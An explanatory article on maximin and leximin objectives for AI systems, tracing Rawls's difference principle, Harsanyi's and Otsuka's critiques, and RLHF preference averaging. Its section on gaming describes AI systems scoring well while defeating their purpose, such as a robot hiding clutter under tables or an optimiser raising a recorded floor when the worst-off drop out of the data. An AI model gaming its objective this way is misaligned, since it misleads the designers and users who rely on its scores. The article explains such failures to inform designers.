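# Worst-off-first objectives for AI: maximin, leximin and how they can be gamed

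## What a worst-off-first rule tells a machine to do

A worst-off-first rule ranks possible outcomes by how the people at the bottom fare. Maximin, the simplest version, considers only the worst-off person in each outcome and ranks highest the outcome where that person is best off. Leximin does the same but breaks ties. If the worst-off are equally well off in two outcomes, it compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Most writers trace the idea to the American philosopher John Rawls. His *A Theory of Justice* (1971) defended the difference principle, which says that social and economic inequalities must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, once basic liberties and fair opportunity are secure.

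Some software already applies rules of this kind. Organisers of citizens' assemblies, which are panels of randomly chosen residents who advise on policy, widely use a leximin algorithm to distribute the chances of being selected, according to *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* by Flanigan, Liang and colleagues. *Fairly Wired* (2025) applies leximin to the division of electricity. In machine learning, engineers often train a model to do as well as possible on the group it serves worst. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) identifies this method as the Rawlsian rule applied to a list of group scores.

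In each case somebody has turned the rule into an objective, which is the quantity or ranking that the machine is set to maximise. The optimiser, which may be a training algorithm, a scheduling program or an AI agent, searches the available options for the one that scores best on that objective. Anything the designer wanted but left out of the objective does not affect the search.

### Outcomes as lists of levels

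To use a worst-off-first rule, the designer first has to write each outcome as a list of levels, one per person. *Cardinal Welfarism* (Moulin, 2002), a textbook chapter on this approach, calls the list a utility profile. Two outcomes with the same list count as equally good, however they came about. It also doesn't matter who is at which level. If Ana is at 10 and Ben at 40 in one outcome, and they swap places in another, the rules treat the two outcomes as equal. So a worst-off-first rule protects the lowest position, whoever occupies it, and the level of that position is called the floor.

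What the numbers measure depends on the problem. Moulin's examples include the distance from a person's home to a public building and the vitamins a person gets from a share of fruit. For an assembly it is the probability of selection, and for a predictive model it is usually some measure of error. Rawls needed a measure for a whole society and chose primary goods, which are rights, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. He reasoned that people want more of these whatever else they want, so we can tell who is badly off without knowing what anyone thinks or feels. Moulin is not fully convinced, because combining several goods into a single index imposes the same trade-offs on everybody. A person who would take a dangerous job for better pay, for example, does not weigh health against wealth as the index does.

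All this assumes that we can compare levels between people, for example to judge that Ana is worse off than Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes level comparisons (whether one person's level is at least as high as another's) from unit comparisons (how large one person's gain is relative to another's loss). Adding up everyone's levels requires unit comparisons, while maximin and leximin require only level comparisons. Rawls counted this as an advantage of the difference principle because, once we know which position is lowest, we need to know only which arrangements are better for the people in it, not how much better.

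Level comparisons can still go badly wrong, as an example from Han and colleagues shows. They predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. Knowing a worker's age could improve the predictions about ten times as much for the non-white group as for the white one. A worst-case rule that measured each group's shortfall from its own best possible model in absolute units gave the non-white group 82% of its achievable improvement, but left the white group with predictions worse than guessing the average. When the researchers instead measured each group's gain as a fraction of what was achievable for it, the worst-case rule gave both groups 57% of their achievable improvement. With the same data and the same worst-first logic, changing the scale changed which group counted as worst off.

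### Four options and three rankings

Take five people, Ana, Ben, Cai, Dee and Eli, and suppose we can measure how each fares on one common scale. A machine has four options:

- A gives them (10, 40, 50, 60, 80).
- B gives them (10, 10, 10, 10, 10).
- C gives them (11, 11, 11, 11, 11).
- D gives them (9, 90, 90, 90, 90).

The least controversial way to compare them is to look for Pareto improvements, changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. Moving from B to A is one, since Ana stays at 10 and the other four rise. Moving from B to C is another. This test can't rank A, C and D, because every switch among them makes someone worse off. To choose among those three, the machine needs a rule for weighing one person's loss against another's gain.

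Write $u_i(x)$ for person $i$'s level in outcome $x$. The utilitarian rule scores an outcome by the sum:

$$\text{Sum}(x) = u_1(x) + u_2(x) + \dots + u_n(x)$$

Maximin scores it by its smallest entry:

$$\text{Floor}(x) = \min_i u_i(x)$$

Leximin sorts each outcome's list from lowest to highest, so that $u_{(1)}(x) \le u_{(2)}(x) \le \dots \le u_{(n)}(x)$. It then compares two sorted lists place by place, starting with the lowest values. Outcome $x$ beats outcome $y$ if $u_{(k)}(x) > u_{(k)}(y)$ at the first place $k$ where the lists differ. If the lists never differ, the outcomes tie.

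| Option | Levels (Ana, Ben, Cai, Dee, Eli) | Sum | Smallest entry | Place by sum | Place by maximin | Place by leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 40, 50, 60, 80 | 240 | 10 | 2nd | 2nd (tie) | 2nd |
| B | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50 | 10 | 4th | 2nd (tie) | 3rd |
| C | 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 55 | 11 | 3rd | 1st | 1st |
| D | 9, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 369 | 9 | 1st | 4th | 4th |

Maximin's best-known defect is that it can produce ties like the one between A and B. Four people are far better off under A and nobody is worse off, yet a machine choosing between the two with a maximin objective might deliver either. Leximin ranks A higher because the lowest entries are equal at 10, and the second-lowest is 40 under A but 10 under B. In general, leximin ranks every Pareto improvement above the outcome it improves on, while maximin may rank the two equally but never ranks the improvement lower.

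The tie-break doesn't affect the choice between A and C. Their sorted lists differ at the first entry, which is 11 for C and 10 for A, so C wins under both rules, even though four of the five people are much worse off under C than under A.

How far is leximin from ordinary addition? Moulin describes a family of formulas that connects the two. One branch of it gives each outcome the score

$$W^q(x) = -\sum_i \frac{1}{u_i(x)^q}$$

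Low levels reduce this score more steeply as $q$ grows. On the four options, $q = 2$ already moves D out of first place and gives the order A, D, C, B. C overtakes A only when $q$ reaches 17, which is a very steep penalty, and the whole order then matches leximin's. Leximin is the limit of the family as $q$ goes to infinity, and no member of the family equals it. Moulin notes that no formula giving each outcome a single number can reproduce the leximin ordering in general. This matters to programmers because most optimisers work by maximising a number, and leximin supplies only a ranking.

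Leximin's ranking at least stays the same under any change of scale that applies to everyone alike and keeps higher levels higher. If we square every entry in the table, or take logarithms, leximin still gives C, A, B, D. Such a change can alter a ranking by sum, as the switch from D to A at $q = 2$ shows.

### Gambling for oneself and sharing among people

Rawls asked people not to call the difference principle "maximin" because decision theorists already used the word for a rule by which one person chooses under great uncertainty.

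*A Theory of Justice* illustrates the original use of maximin with an example. A person must pick one of three decisions without knowing which of three circumstances holds. Depending on the circumstance, the first decision pays −$700, $800 or $1,200, the second −$800, $700 or $1,400, and the third $500, $600 or $800. Maximin selects the third because its worst result is a gain of $500, while the others could lose $700 and $800.

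As in the table of options, the rule picks the row whose smallest entry is largest. But in the gamble, only one of the three circumstances comes about, and the same person lives with the result, whereas in option A all five entries come about at once, each for a different person. An argument for or against caution with one's own money is therefore not by itself an argument for or against putting Ana first. Rawls feared that a shared name would suggest that the difference principle depends on an extreme dislike of risk. He denied that it does, although the gambling rule plays a part in the book's argument for the principle.

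Economists and computer scientists have mostly ignored the request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the maximin formula as a version of the difference principle, and work on algorithms now ordinarily uses the sharing sense. The same entry says Rawls endorsed leximin, which slightly overstates his support. He did state a "lexical difference principle" with the same tie-breaks as leximin, but he thought real cases were unlikely to require it and kept using the simpler form.

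### Why designers choose it

Option D shows the attraction of a worst-off-first rule. The sum ranks D first because, compared with A, four people gain 130 points between them and Ana loses only one. Many people would accept that trade. But if the scale ends at zero, the sum would rank D above A however low Ana's score was, because even with Ana at 0, D's total would be 360 against A's 240.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves a general version of this for AI training. Suppose a change to a model lowers its performance by $\Delta$ for a hard-to-serve share $\varepsilon$ of the preferences it has to serve, and raises it by $\Delta$ for the rest. The average changes by $(1 - 2\varepsilon)\Delta$, which is positive whenever $\varepsilon$ is less than half. If $\varepsilon$ is 10% and $\Delta$ is 5 points, the average rises by 4 points while performance for the worst-served preferences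 drops by 5. Training on the average therefore rewards a change that training on the worst case penalises.

Training a language model already involves a choice of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its score becomes the objective. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when people disagree, fitting one score to all of them amounts to a voting rule, whether or not anyone intended it. Under ideal conditions, the usual method ranks answers by how often a randomly drawn person prefers them to a randomly drawn alternative, which is an average over people. This tends to favour compromise answers to which no group strongly objects, as Halpern and colleagues observe, but it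 does not guarantee that any group will find the answers acceptable.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) give a small example of this in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*. They simulated 60 raters, split equally between those who liked concise, detailed and technical answers, and fitted a single reward model to their comparisons. The model agreed with the best-served group 56% of the time and with the other two about 40% and 41%. For those two groups it did worse than chance (50%), ranking answers against their preferences more often than not. With only 60 simulated raters and 20 prompts, the study illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real system.

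*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes designers who want a high total together with a guaranteed minimum for each person, rather than a ranking by the worst-off alone. It lists the maximin value as one possible minimum. Which rule seems right also depends on the context. In one of Moulin's examples, people in a shared room like different radio stations. Maximising the sum plays the most popular station all day, while the egalitarian rule gives each of the five stations a fifth of the time, which is appealing if the stations carry news from people's home towns. If the choice is instead between five sinking boats, only one of which a rescuer can reach, hardly anyone would hesitate to help the fullest boat, and Moulin finds maximising the sum compelling in that case.

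### What counts as gaming

Gaming means scoring well on an objective in a way that defeats the purpose somebody chose it for. It needs no ill will, and a very simple program can do it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems doing unexpected things, many of them examples of gaming, and gives the example of a household robot to explain the problem. The robot's owner wants a clean house with everything where it belongs, but its objective is to minimise visible clutter, so it can score very well by stuffing things under tables and into the wrong cupboards.

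A worst-off-first objective can fail in three ways. In one, the rule itself is at fault, because the machine obeys it exactly, with true figures, and still produces a bad result, as when it picks C over A.

The recorded figures may also differ from the facts. The real floor is how the worst-off position actually fares, and the recorded floor is the lowest level the system measures. An optimiser tries to raise the recorded floor, because its objective uses that one. If Ana drops out of the data under option A, the recorded floor rises from 10 to 40, but nobody is better off.

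Finally, people may misreport how well off they are, because a worst-off-first rule gives priority to those who look badly off. Moulin shows that under an egalitarian rule people gain by understating how much they benefit, while under a rule that maximizes the sum they gain by exaggerating it. If Eli, whose true level in option A is 80, reports 8, Eli will appear to be the worst-off person in that option, and the machine will try to raise Eli's level before Ana's.

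## Why Rawls put the worst-off first

Rawls wanted an alternative to utilitarianism, the view that the right institutions are those that produce the most satisfaction, either in total or per person. Utilitarians usually oppose slavery because they expect it to lower the total, but Rawls did not want anyone's basic rights to depend on such uncertain calculations. He proposed two principles. The first guarantees everyone the same basic liberties and takes priority over the second, which governs inequality and contains the difference principle.

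Rawls made two different arguments for putting the worst-off first. The first is that choosing principles is a gamble, and a sensible person would play safe. The second is about what people who cooperate owe one another. The first is better known, but in his later work he rested the difference principle mainly on the second.

### An agreement behind a veil

Both arguments use the original position, an imagined meeting at which people agree on the principles that will govern their society's main institutions, such as its constitution, property law and economy. They choose from a list of well-known theories of justice, including utilitarianism, and each tries to get the best terms for themselves and their descendants. They know general facts about economics, politics and psychology, but a veil of ignorance hides their own class, race, sex, talents, religion, aims in life and attitude to risk.

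The veil prevents people from bargaining for their own group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* compares it with the social contract of the English philosopher John Locke, in which people know who they are. Men with property could strike a deal in which women and poorer men give up equal political rights in return for the benefits of government. Nobody behind the veil would have reason to propose this, since anyone might turn out to have no vote.

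The agreement in Rawls's original position never took place, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that hypothetical agreements don't bind anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the original position is a thought experiment for working out what our existing convictions commit us to, and that it creates no new obligations. If we already believe that being born rich or talented gives a person no claim to better terms, we have reason to accept the principles people would choose without knowing whether they were rich or talented.

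Rawls used the case of a slaveholder to show how much depends on this choice. The slaveholder tells his slaves that slavery produces the highest average happiness in their society, and that behind the veil he would have chosen to maximise average happiness even at the risk of becoming a slave himself. Rawls thought the slaves would be wrong to answer that nobody ever ran that risk, because his own theory also relies on an agreement that never happened. They have to show instead that people in the original position would reject the slaveholder's principle.

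### When it makes sense to assume the worst

Rawls first argues informally that the parties (his name for the people behind the veil) would begin with equality, because none of them has grounds to expect more than an equal share or reason to accept less. But if higher pay for some jobs would leave everyone with more than an equal division would, the parties would have no reason to forbid it, since Rawls assumes that they don't envy each other. Because they start from equality, "those who benefit least have, so to speak, a veto" over any inequality.

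Rawls then looks for a more systematic argument and introduces maximin as a rule for gambles. He says his two principles are the ones a person would choose for a society in which an enemy was going to assign them their place. The parties don't have such an enemy and shouldn't pretend that they do. Rawls agrees that maximin is usually a poor guide to uncertain choices, so he asks whether something else about the parties' situation calls for the same caution.

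The gain-and-loss table described earlier shows why. Here it is with the average result of each decision under two assumptions about the odds:

| Decision | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Average if all three are equally likely | Average if the chances are 10%, 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −$700 | $800 | $1,200 | $433 | $830 |
| Second | −$800 | $700 | $1,400 | $433 | $865 |
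| Third | $500 | $600 | $800 | $633 | $680 |

Maximin selects the third decision whatever the odds. If all three circumstances are equally likely, the third decision also has the best average payoff. If the first circumstance has a 10% chance and the other two have 45% each, the third decision pays $185 less on average than the second. Someone who knew those odds and could afford to lose $800 would have little reason to follow maximin.

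Rawls took from the economist William Fellner three features of a situation that make maximin more reasonable:

- The person has no reliable way to judge how likely each circumstance is. In the table, they could not work out either column of averages.
- The person cares very little about anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees. They might need $500 to pay off a debt, for example, and have no great use for more.
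- The other options have outcomes that the person could hardly accept. Losing $700 might cost them their home.

Rawls says the original position has all three features to a high degree. The veil hides the odds, and the parties know too little about the possible societies to draw up the table. They also have to justify their choice to their descendants, and a guess about the odds would be a weak defence. His two principles guarantee equal liberties and a satisfactory minimum, and he argues that the parties would not risk these for extra wealth. Utilitarianism might justify serious violations of liberty under some conditions. Rawls argues that taking this chance would be unwise when a safer alternative is available, though he does not try to prove that utilitarianism would justify such violations.

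### Harsanyi's objection

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975) attacks this reasoning with an example. A person living in New York has two job offers: a tedious, badly paid one in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago that requires flying there the next day. The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, which is worse than having a bad job in New York. Maximin therefore requires the person to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much they want the better job.

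The usual alternative is to maximise expected utility. Utility here is a number for how much a person values an outcome, and expected utility multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose you give the bad job a utility of 0, the good job 1 and death −100,000. If the chance of a crash is $p$, flying to Chicago has an expected utility of

$$(1-p)\times 1 + p\times(-100{,}000) = 1 - 100{,}001\,p$$

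This is above zero, so flying is better than staying, whenever $p$ is less than about one in 100,000. Even a person who dreads death that much should fly if the risk is small enough. Under maximin, the person should stay however small the risk is, and Harsanyi observed that anyone who lived by the rule could never cross a street.

Rawls had given a similar example, in which one option yields either 0 or $n$ and the other yields either $1/n$ or 1. Maximin always selects the second option, because $1/n$ is more than 0. When $n$ is 1,000, it gives up a possible 1,000 to raise the worst case from 0 to 0.001. Rawls agreed that at some point this becomes irrational, but he thought such extreme choices would not arise for a real society governed by his principles.

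Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but argued that it does so only when maximising expected utility would lead to the same choices, or nearly the same. The equal-chances column of Rawls's table is an example.

He also had a positive argument, which he had first published in the 1950s. Suppose a person behind the veil assumes an equal chance of being anyone in a society of $n$ people. Their expected utility is then

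$$\frac{1}{n}u_1 + \frac{1}{n}u_2 + \dots + \frac{1}{n}u_n = \frac{u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_n}{n}$$

The right-hand side is the average utility of the society. A rational person behind the veil would therefore choose whichever society has the highest average, so the original position would support utilitarianism.

Suppose the levels in the earlier options A (10, 40, 50, 60, 80), B (five 10s), C (five 11s) and D (9, 90, 90, 90, 90) are utilities. The options average 48, 10, 11 and 73.8, so Harsanyi's chooser picks D. A maximin chooser picks C, which guarantees 11, giving up D's four-in-five chance of 90 to avoid its one-in-five chance of 9.

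Harsanyi thought the difference principle was a bad guide to moral decisions as well as to bets. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy and would recover fully with the drug. The other has terminal cancer and would live a few months longer with it. Under the difference principle, the doctor would treat the cancer patient, who is worse off, while Harsanyi would treat the patient who would benefit more. Rawls replied that he meant the principle for a society's main institutions, not for small-scale decisions like a doctor's.

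### Can the parties do without probabilities?

*A Theory of Justice* already contained a reply to the equal-chances argument. The argument relies on the principle of insufficient reason, under which we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no evidence favouring one over another. If one of two urns is in front of us and we don't know which, for example, we should give each a 50% chance. Rawls thought that the parties would give little weight to odds that rest on ignorance alone, because their choice is too important. It also binds their descendants, and people are more reluctant to take great risks on their descendants' behalf than on their own.

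Rawls considered an argument, based on the work of the economist Francis Edgeworth, that might give the parties better evidence that the odds are equal. If a society makes many decisions and maximises utility each time, each person will lose from some decisions and gain from others, and everyone should gain overall in the long run. Rawls answered that this works only if the decisions are small and people move between social positions more or less at random. A country that removes its tariffs on imported food may permanently shift income from landowners to industrial workers, and later decisions need not make up the landowners' loss. Most people stay near the social position where they started, which is why Rawls thought principles of justice were needed.

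Harsanyi doubted that anyone can avoid using probabilities. Suppose you can choose between two free bets, one that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If you choose the first, you are acting as if the candidate has at least a 50% chance of winning, and if you choose the second, at most a 50% chance. A maximin chooser likewise acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so. Harsanyi saw no justification for assuming that one will almost certainly be the worst-off person in society. He also used Rawls's point about descendants against maximin. Everyone except the worst-off person, he said, could complain that their ancestor had given that person's interests too much weight.

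The bet shows what a person's choices imply if the person follows the usual axioms of decision theory. It doesn't show that odds based on no evidence deserve as much trust as odds based on a great deal of it, which is the claim Rawls disputed. He could also deny that his argument relies on unusual timidity, because the veil hides the parties' own attitudes to risk. He accepted that if normal people would be very cautious in such a choice, a version of average utility that reflected their caution might come close to the difference principle in practice.

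*When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness* (Chung, 2022) describes several positions that later philosophers have found between the two. Lara Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but lets the parties give extra weight to bad outcomes. They then choose a principle that counts everyone's well-being but gives more weight to people who are relatively badly off. Orri Stefánsson assumes that the parties prefer known odds to unknown ones and gets another principle that favours equality. Stefánsson suggests that the veil may be unable to settle the dispute, because small changes in the assumptions change the answer.

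Chung tries to avoid the question of risk by modelling the economies that utilitarianism and Rawls's principles would produce. When people's productive abilities differ enough, everyone in the model has higher well-being under utilitarianism. If that is right, the parties should choose utilitarianism whatever their attitude to risk. Rawls's principles are meant to favour the worst-off, but they can still leave them with lower well-being because the difference principle maximises their primary goods instead.

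### What Rawls later conceded

Three years after publishing *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls set out in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) to defend the difference principle without the gambling rule. In a preface written in 1990 for the book's revised edition, he said he should have presented his case as two separate comparisons.

In one comparison, the parties choose between Rawls's two principles and average utility alone. The argument for playing safe is strongest here, because some people might lose their basic liberties under average utility. In the other, both options protect basic liberties and fair opportunity, and they differ only in whether they add the difference principle or average utility. Rawls still favoured the difference principle, but he admitted that the case for it was "less evident" and would probably never be as strong as the case for the liberties.

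The most serious rival in this second comparison is restricted utility, which protects the liberties, guarantees everyone a decent minimum and then maximises the average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, Rawls later acknowledged that the maximin rule alone cannot justify choosing the difference principle over such a rival. Maximin is reasonable only if the alternatives could turn out intolerably badly, and a decent minimum removes that danger.

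In the four options, suppose that a level of 10 is enough for a decent life. Restricted utility rules out D, where one person has 9, and picks A, which has the highest average of the other three. Maximin picks C. Someone behind the veil who prefers restricted utility risks getting Ana's 10 when they could have had 11. Few people would call that a grave risk, and in return they have a four-in-five chance of getting 40 or more.

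### The argument from reciprocity

This left Rawls needing another reason to prefer the difference principle, and he found it in reciprocity, the idea that people who cooperate should all benefit on terms they can justify to one another. The philosopher Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, a draft paper, gives incomes that help to explain the argument. The society has two groups of equal size. If we also assume that an equal division would give everyone $30,000, the options are:

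| Arrangement | Less advantaged group | More advantaged group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Difference principle | $50,000 | $75,000 | $62,500 |
| Restricted utility | $40,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 |

Equal division produces little because taxes remove any difference in earnings, so nobody gains by training for a harder job. As the government lowers taxes on high earners, people produce more, and at first both groups become richer. Under the difference principle, the government stops lowering taxes when the less advantaged group's income peaks, here at $50,000. If taxes fall further, the more advantaged continue to gain but the less advantaged start to lose. The average keeps rising for a while, so under restricted utility the government lowers taxes further.

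Rawls argues that free and equal people would start from an equal division and agree to every change that benefits both the more and the less advantaged. The difference principle stops at the point beyond which one group can gain only if the other loses. By agreeing to stop there, the more advantaged show that they will not enrich themselves at the expense of people who have less.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that if the less advantaged can demand as much as possible in return for cooperating, talented people can demand the same for themselves. Rawls replied that the more advantaged have already benefited from talents and social positions they did nothing to deserve. They also need everyone else's willing cooperation, and can expect it only on reasonable terms.

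The argument still has a gap, because the parties in the original position choose out of self-interest and have no direct concern for reciprocity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls tried to close it by arguing that the parties want principles they can live with and want to keep their self-respect wherever they end up. Under restricted utility, the less advantaged must accept a lower income all their lives so that richer people can have more. Rawls expected many of them to become discouraged and withdraw from public life. He also expected endless disputes over the size of the minimum, whereas the difference principle sets it as high as possible.

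These are predictions about how people would behave. The encyclopedia supports them with the low political participation of the poor in modern welfare states. That fits what Rawls expected, but it doesn't show that the difference principle would do better than a more generous minimum.

### Otsuka's criticism

Otsuka argues that Rawls's route from equal division to the difference principle is arbitrary. In the table, both the difference principle and restricted utility leave everyone better off than equal division. The difference principle comes first only if we imagine society lowering taxes a little at a time and checking at each step that both groups still gain. But a society choosing its principles can compare equal division with restricted utility directly. If we start from restricted utility instead, moving to the difference principle costs the more advantaged $25,000 each and gives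 the less advantaged $10,000 each.

Otsuka also thinks that the original position favours restricted utility. A person with an equal chance of being in either group can expect $70,000 under restricted utility, with its guaranteed minimum to protect them from disaster, and $62,500 under the difference principle. Everyone behind the veil would gain in expectation from restricted utility, so mutual benefit seems to support it.

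Otsuka still defends the difference principle, but with a different idea of reciprocity, taken from the philosophers T. M. Scanlon and Thomas Nagel. On this view, terms are fair if nobody could reasonably reject them when we compare people's objections one pair at a time. Under restricted utility, a person with $40,000 can object that the more advantaged, who would have had $75,000 anyway, got another $25,000 at the expense of someone who had less. The more advantaged have no equally strong objection to the difference principle, because it still leaves them better off than the other group.

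An example of Nagel's shows why the veil can miss such objections. A family with one healthy child and one disabled child must choose between moving to a city, where the children's levels of well-being would be 20 and 10, and a suburb, where they would be 25 and 6. The total is higher in the suburb, but the disabled child has the stronger claim, and Otsuka thinks the family should move to the city. If there is instead only one child, who has a 50% chance of being disabled, the child's expected level is 15 in the city and 15.5 in the suburb, and Otsuka would choose the suburb. The possible loss and gain then belong to the same child, whereas with two children one would lose so that the other could gain. The veil treats the two cases alike because it turns a conflict between several people into one person's gamble.

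Otsuka's version has its own difficulty, because the worst-off may be different people under different arrangements. Suppose a country can specialise either in computing, which rewards mathematical skill, or in industry, which rewards manual skill. In a computing economy under the difference principle, mechanics are the less advantaged group and earn $50,000. In an industrial economy under restricted utility, they would earn $100,000, while mathematicians would earn $40,000. The mechanics can therefore object that the difference principle costs them $50,000 each.

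Otsuka weighs this against the mathematicians' objections to the industrial economy. The mathematicians would lose less, $35,000, but they would be poorer than the mechanics are in the computing economy, and the gap between the groups would be $60,000 instead of $25,000. Otsuka judges that the balance favours the difference principle, but accepts that other figures could reverse this. On this account the difference principle is no longer fundamental, because it follows from a more basic concern with people's objections, and only under certain economic conditions.

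### What people choose

Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, also put real people behind a simple veil of ignorance. They recruited participants in the United States online and gave each of them 20 problems about a hotel manager who has to serve the same drink to two guests. A table showed how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. In one problem, the drinks would give the two guests 3 and 4, 5 and 8, 4 and 11, or 2 and 12. The second drink is best under maximin, while the third has the highest total.

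The experiment had five versions, with 33 to 36 participants in each. In four of them, participants chose on behalf of other people, either as the manager or by saying what a robot manager should do. Maximin described their choices best, and when the researchers fitted a single set of weights to everyone's choices in each version, maximin received all the weight. This held whether the manager was a person or a robot, and whether the guests were friends or strangers.

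In the fifth version, the 33 participants learned that they were one of the guests but not which one. The weights were almost even, at 0.52 for maximin and 0.48 for the highest total, so the veil made people less inclined to put the worst-off first. Rawls himself remarked that we take risks for ourselves more readily than for others, which may explain this, although the experiment did not test it.

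The result does little to show whether Rawls was right about the original position, because the task lacked the features that he thought made maximin reasonable. There were only two guests, so participants could easily see that they had an even chance of being either. Every drink had a positive value for both guests, so nobody faced an outcome they could hardly accept. Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational in such choices, and the fact that many people followed it would not have changed his mind.

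A designer can learn from choices like these which rule people would want a machine to follow in a similar task, but not whether that rule is just. For Rawls, the original position has authority because its conditions express convictions about fairness, and a vote among people who aren't under those conditions lacks that authority. Studies of real people could do more to test his factual predictions, such as whether a guaranteed minimum would leave the less advantaged discouraged and resentful.

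Gates and colleagues also deliberately left need and merit out of the task. The worst-off guest is the one who enjoys the drink less, and may well be better off than the other guest in every other way.

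## The conditions Rawls attached to the difference principle

Rawls meant the difference principle for a society's main institutions, not for small decisions such as choosing a drink for two hotel guests. He ranked other requirements above it and relied on a theory of how those institutions work. A designer who turns the principle into an objective for a machine can easily omit all of these conditions.

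### Liberties and opportunities come first

Rawls's difference principle applies only after a society has given everyone the same basic liberties, and then fair equality of opportunity. The inequalities that remain, mostly in income, wealth and authority, must benefit the least advantaged. The basic liberties include voting and holding office, free speech, freedom of conscience, personal property, and protection from assault and arbitrary arrest. Owning factories and making whatever contracts one likes are not basic liberties, so a government may limit them to help the worst-off.

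Rawls calls this ordering the priority of liberty. Suppose a government could raise the lowest incomes by a fifth if it abolished elections. Rawls rules this out in all but exceptional circumstances, even if the poor would willingly agree to the exchange. A society may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty. A restriction on everyone must strengthen the whole system of liberties they share, and an unequal liberty must be acceptable to the people who have less of it.

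Fair opportunity has a similar priority over the difference principle. It requires that people with the same talent and motivation have roughly the same prospects, whatever class they come from. Burke and Hegel defended hereditary elites by arguing that such families govern well and everyone benefits. Rawls answers that even if an elite's privileges benefit everyone, including the poorest, they are justified only if abolishing them would leave disadvantaged people with even fewer opportunities.

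Since the liberties belong to everyone, they protect the better off as well as the worst off. A government could not jail rich people without trial to raise the lowest incomes. The liberties also limit what the rich can gain, because Rawls capped the advantages of the most favoured group at the point where those advantages would affect politics unjustly, even if the difference principle alone would allow more.

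### Rules for institutions

Rawls used the term "basic structure" for a society's major institutions taken together as one system, including the constitution, markets, forms of property and the family. He made it his main subject because it affects people's prospects deeply and from birth. He saw no reason to assume that principles suited to the basic structure would also suit private associations or everyday customs.

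Rawls used gambling to explain the difference between judging institutions and judging single decisions. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the money each has at the end is fairly held, however unequal the amounts. We can't tell from the amounts alone whether they are fairly held, because theft could have produced the same amounts. Rawls wanted distribution to work in a similar way. Once the institutions are just, people work and trade under public rules, and each is entitled to what the rules promised. He thought it was a mistake to require every transaction to be just in itself.

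The difference principle therefore doesn't apply to the division of particular goods among people "who may be identified by their proper names". The choice among options A to D, which gave levels to Ana, Ben, Cai, Dee and Eli, is such a division. Rawls says there is no answer to the abstract question of which way of dividing a given stock of things among known people is more just.

The people in Rawls's theory are representatives of social positions, such as the unskilled worker. Their expectations are the primary goods that someone in that position can look forward to over a lifetime. Rawls kept the number of positions small and ignored distinctions such as the one between dairy and wheat farmers. For most purposes he gave each person only two positions, equal citizen and a place in the distribution of income and wealth. An unskilled worker who loses money through a risky choice may end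 up far below other unskilled workers without lowering the minimum as Rawls defined it.

In his 1990 preface, Rawls added that the principle makes most sense in a society that spreads wealth and education widely from the start. He contrasted this with a welfare state, which identifies people in need at the end of each period and tops up their incomes. A program that repeatedly finds and raises the lowest current level is more like the welfare state.

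### How the positions move together

Rawls illustrated the principle with a graph of three groups' expectations, which start out equal. The horizontal axis shows the expectations of the most favoured group, and two curves show how those of the middle and least favoured groups change as the most favoured gain. The difference principle selects the point where the least favoured group's curve is highest.

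The numbers below are invented, but the groups come from Rawls's illustration. Each pair gives the gains over equality for semi-skilled and unskilled workers, in that order.

| Entrepreneurs' gain | Both assumptions hold | Chain connection fails | Close-knitness fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 10 | 5, 3 | 5, 3 | 5, 3 |
| 20 | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 9, 5 |
| 30 | 12, 6 | 8, 6 | 12, 5 |
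| 40 | 14, 5 | 7, 5 | 14, 5 |

Positions are chain-connected if every change that benefits both the most and the least advantaged also benefits everyone in between (Mandle 2014, *Chain connection*). In the column where chain connection fails, the move from 20 to 30 helps entrepreneurs and unskilled workers but leaves semi-skilled workers one point worse off. The difference principle still requires the move. Rawls says that in such cases the better-off should not have a veto over benefits for the least favoured.

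Positions are close-knit if none can change without all the others changing. *Close-knitness* (2015) describes this as expectations going up and down together, but Mandle requires only that they all change, in either direction. Mandle's version fits the curves better, because Rawls allows the middle curve to rise where the lowest one falls, as between 30 and 40 in the column where both assumptions hold.

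Where close-knitness fails, entrepreneurs and semi-skilled workers can gain without affecting unskilled workers. In the last column, the unskilled get 5 whether entrepreneurs gain 20, 30 or 40, so maximin ranks the three equally. Rawls's lexical difference principle, which applies leximin to representative positions, selects 40, where semi-skilled workers do best. Rawls doubted that anyone would need this principle, because if the better-off could gain a great deal, there would surely be some way to pass part of it down, for example through a tax.

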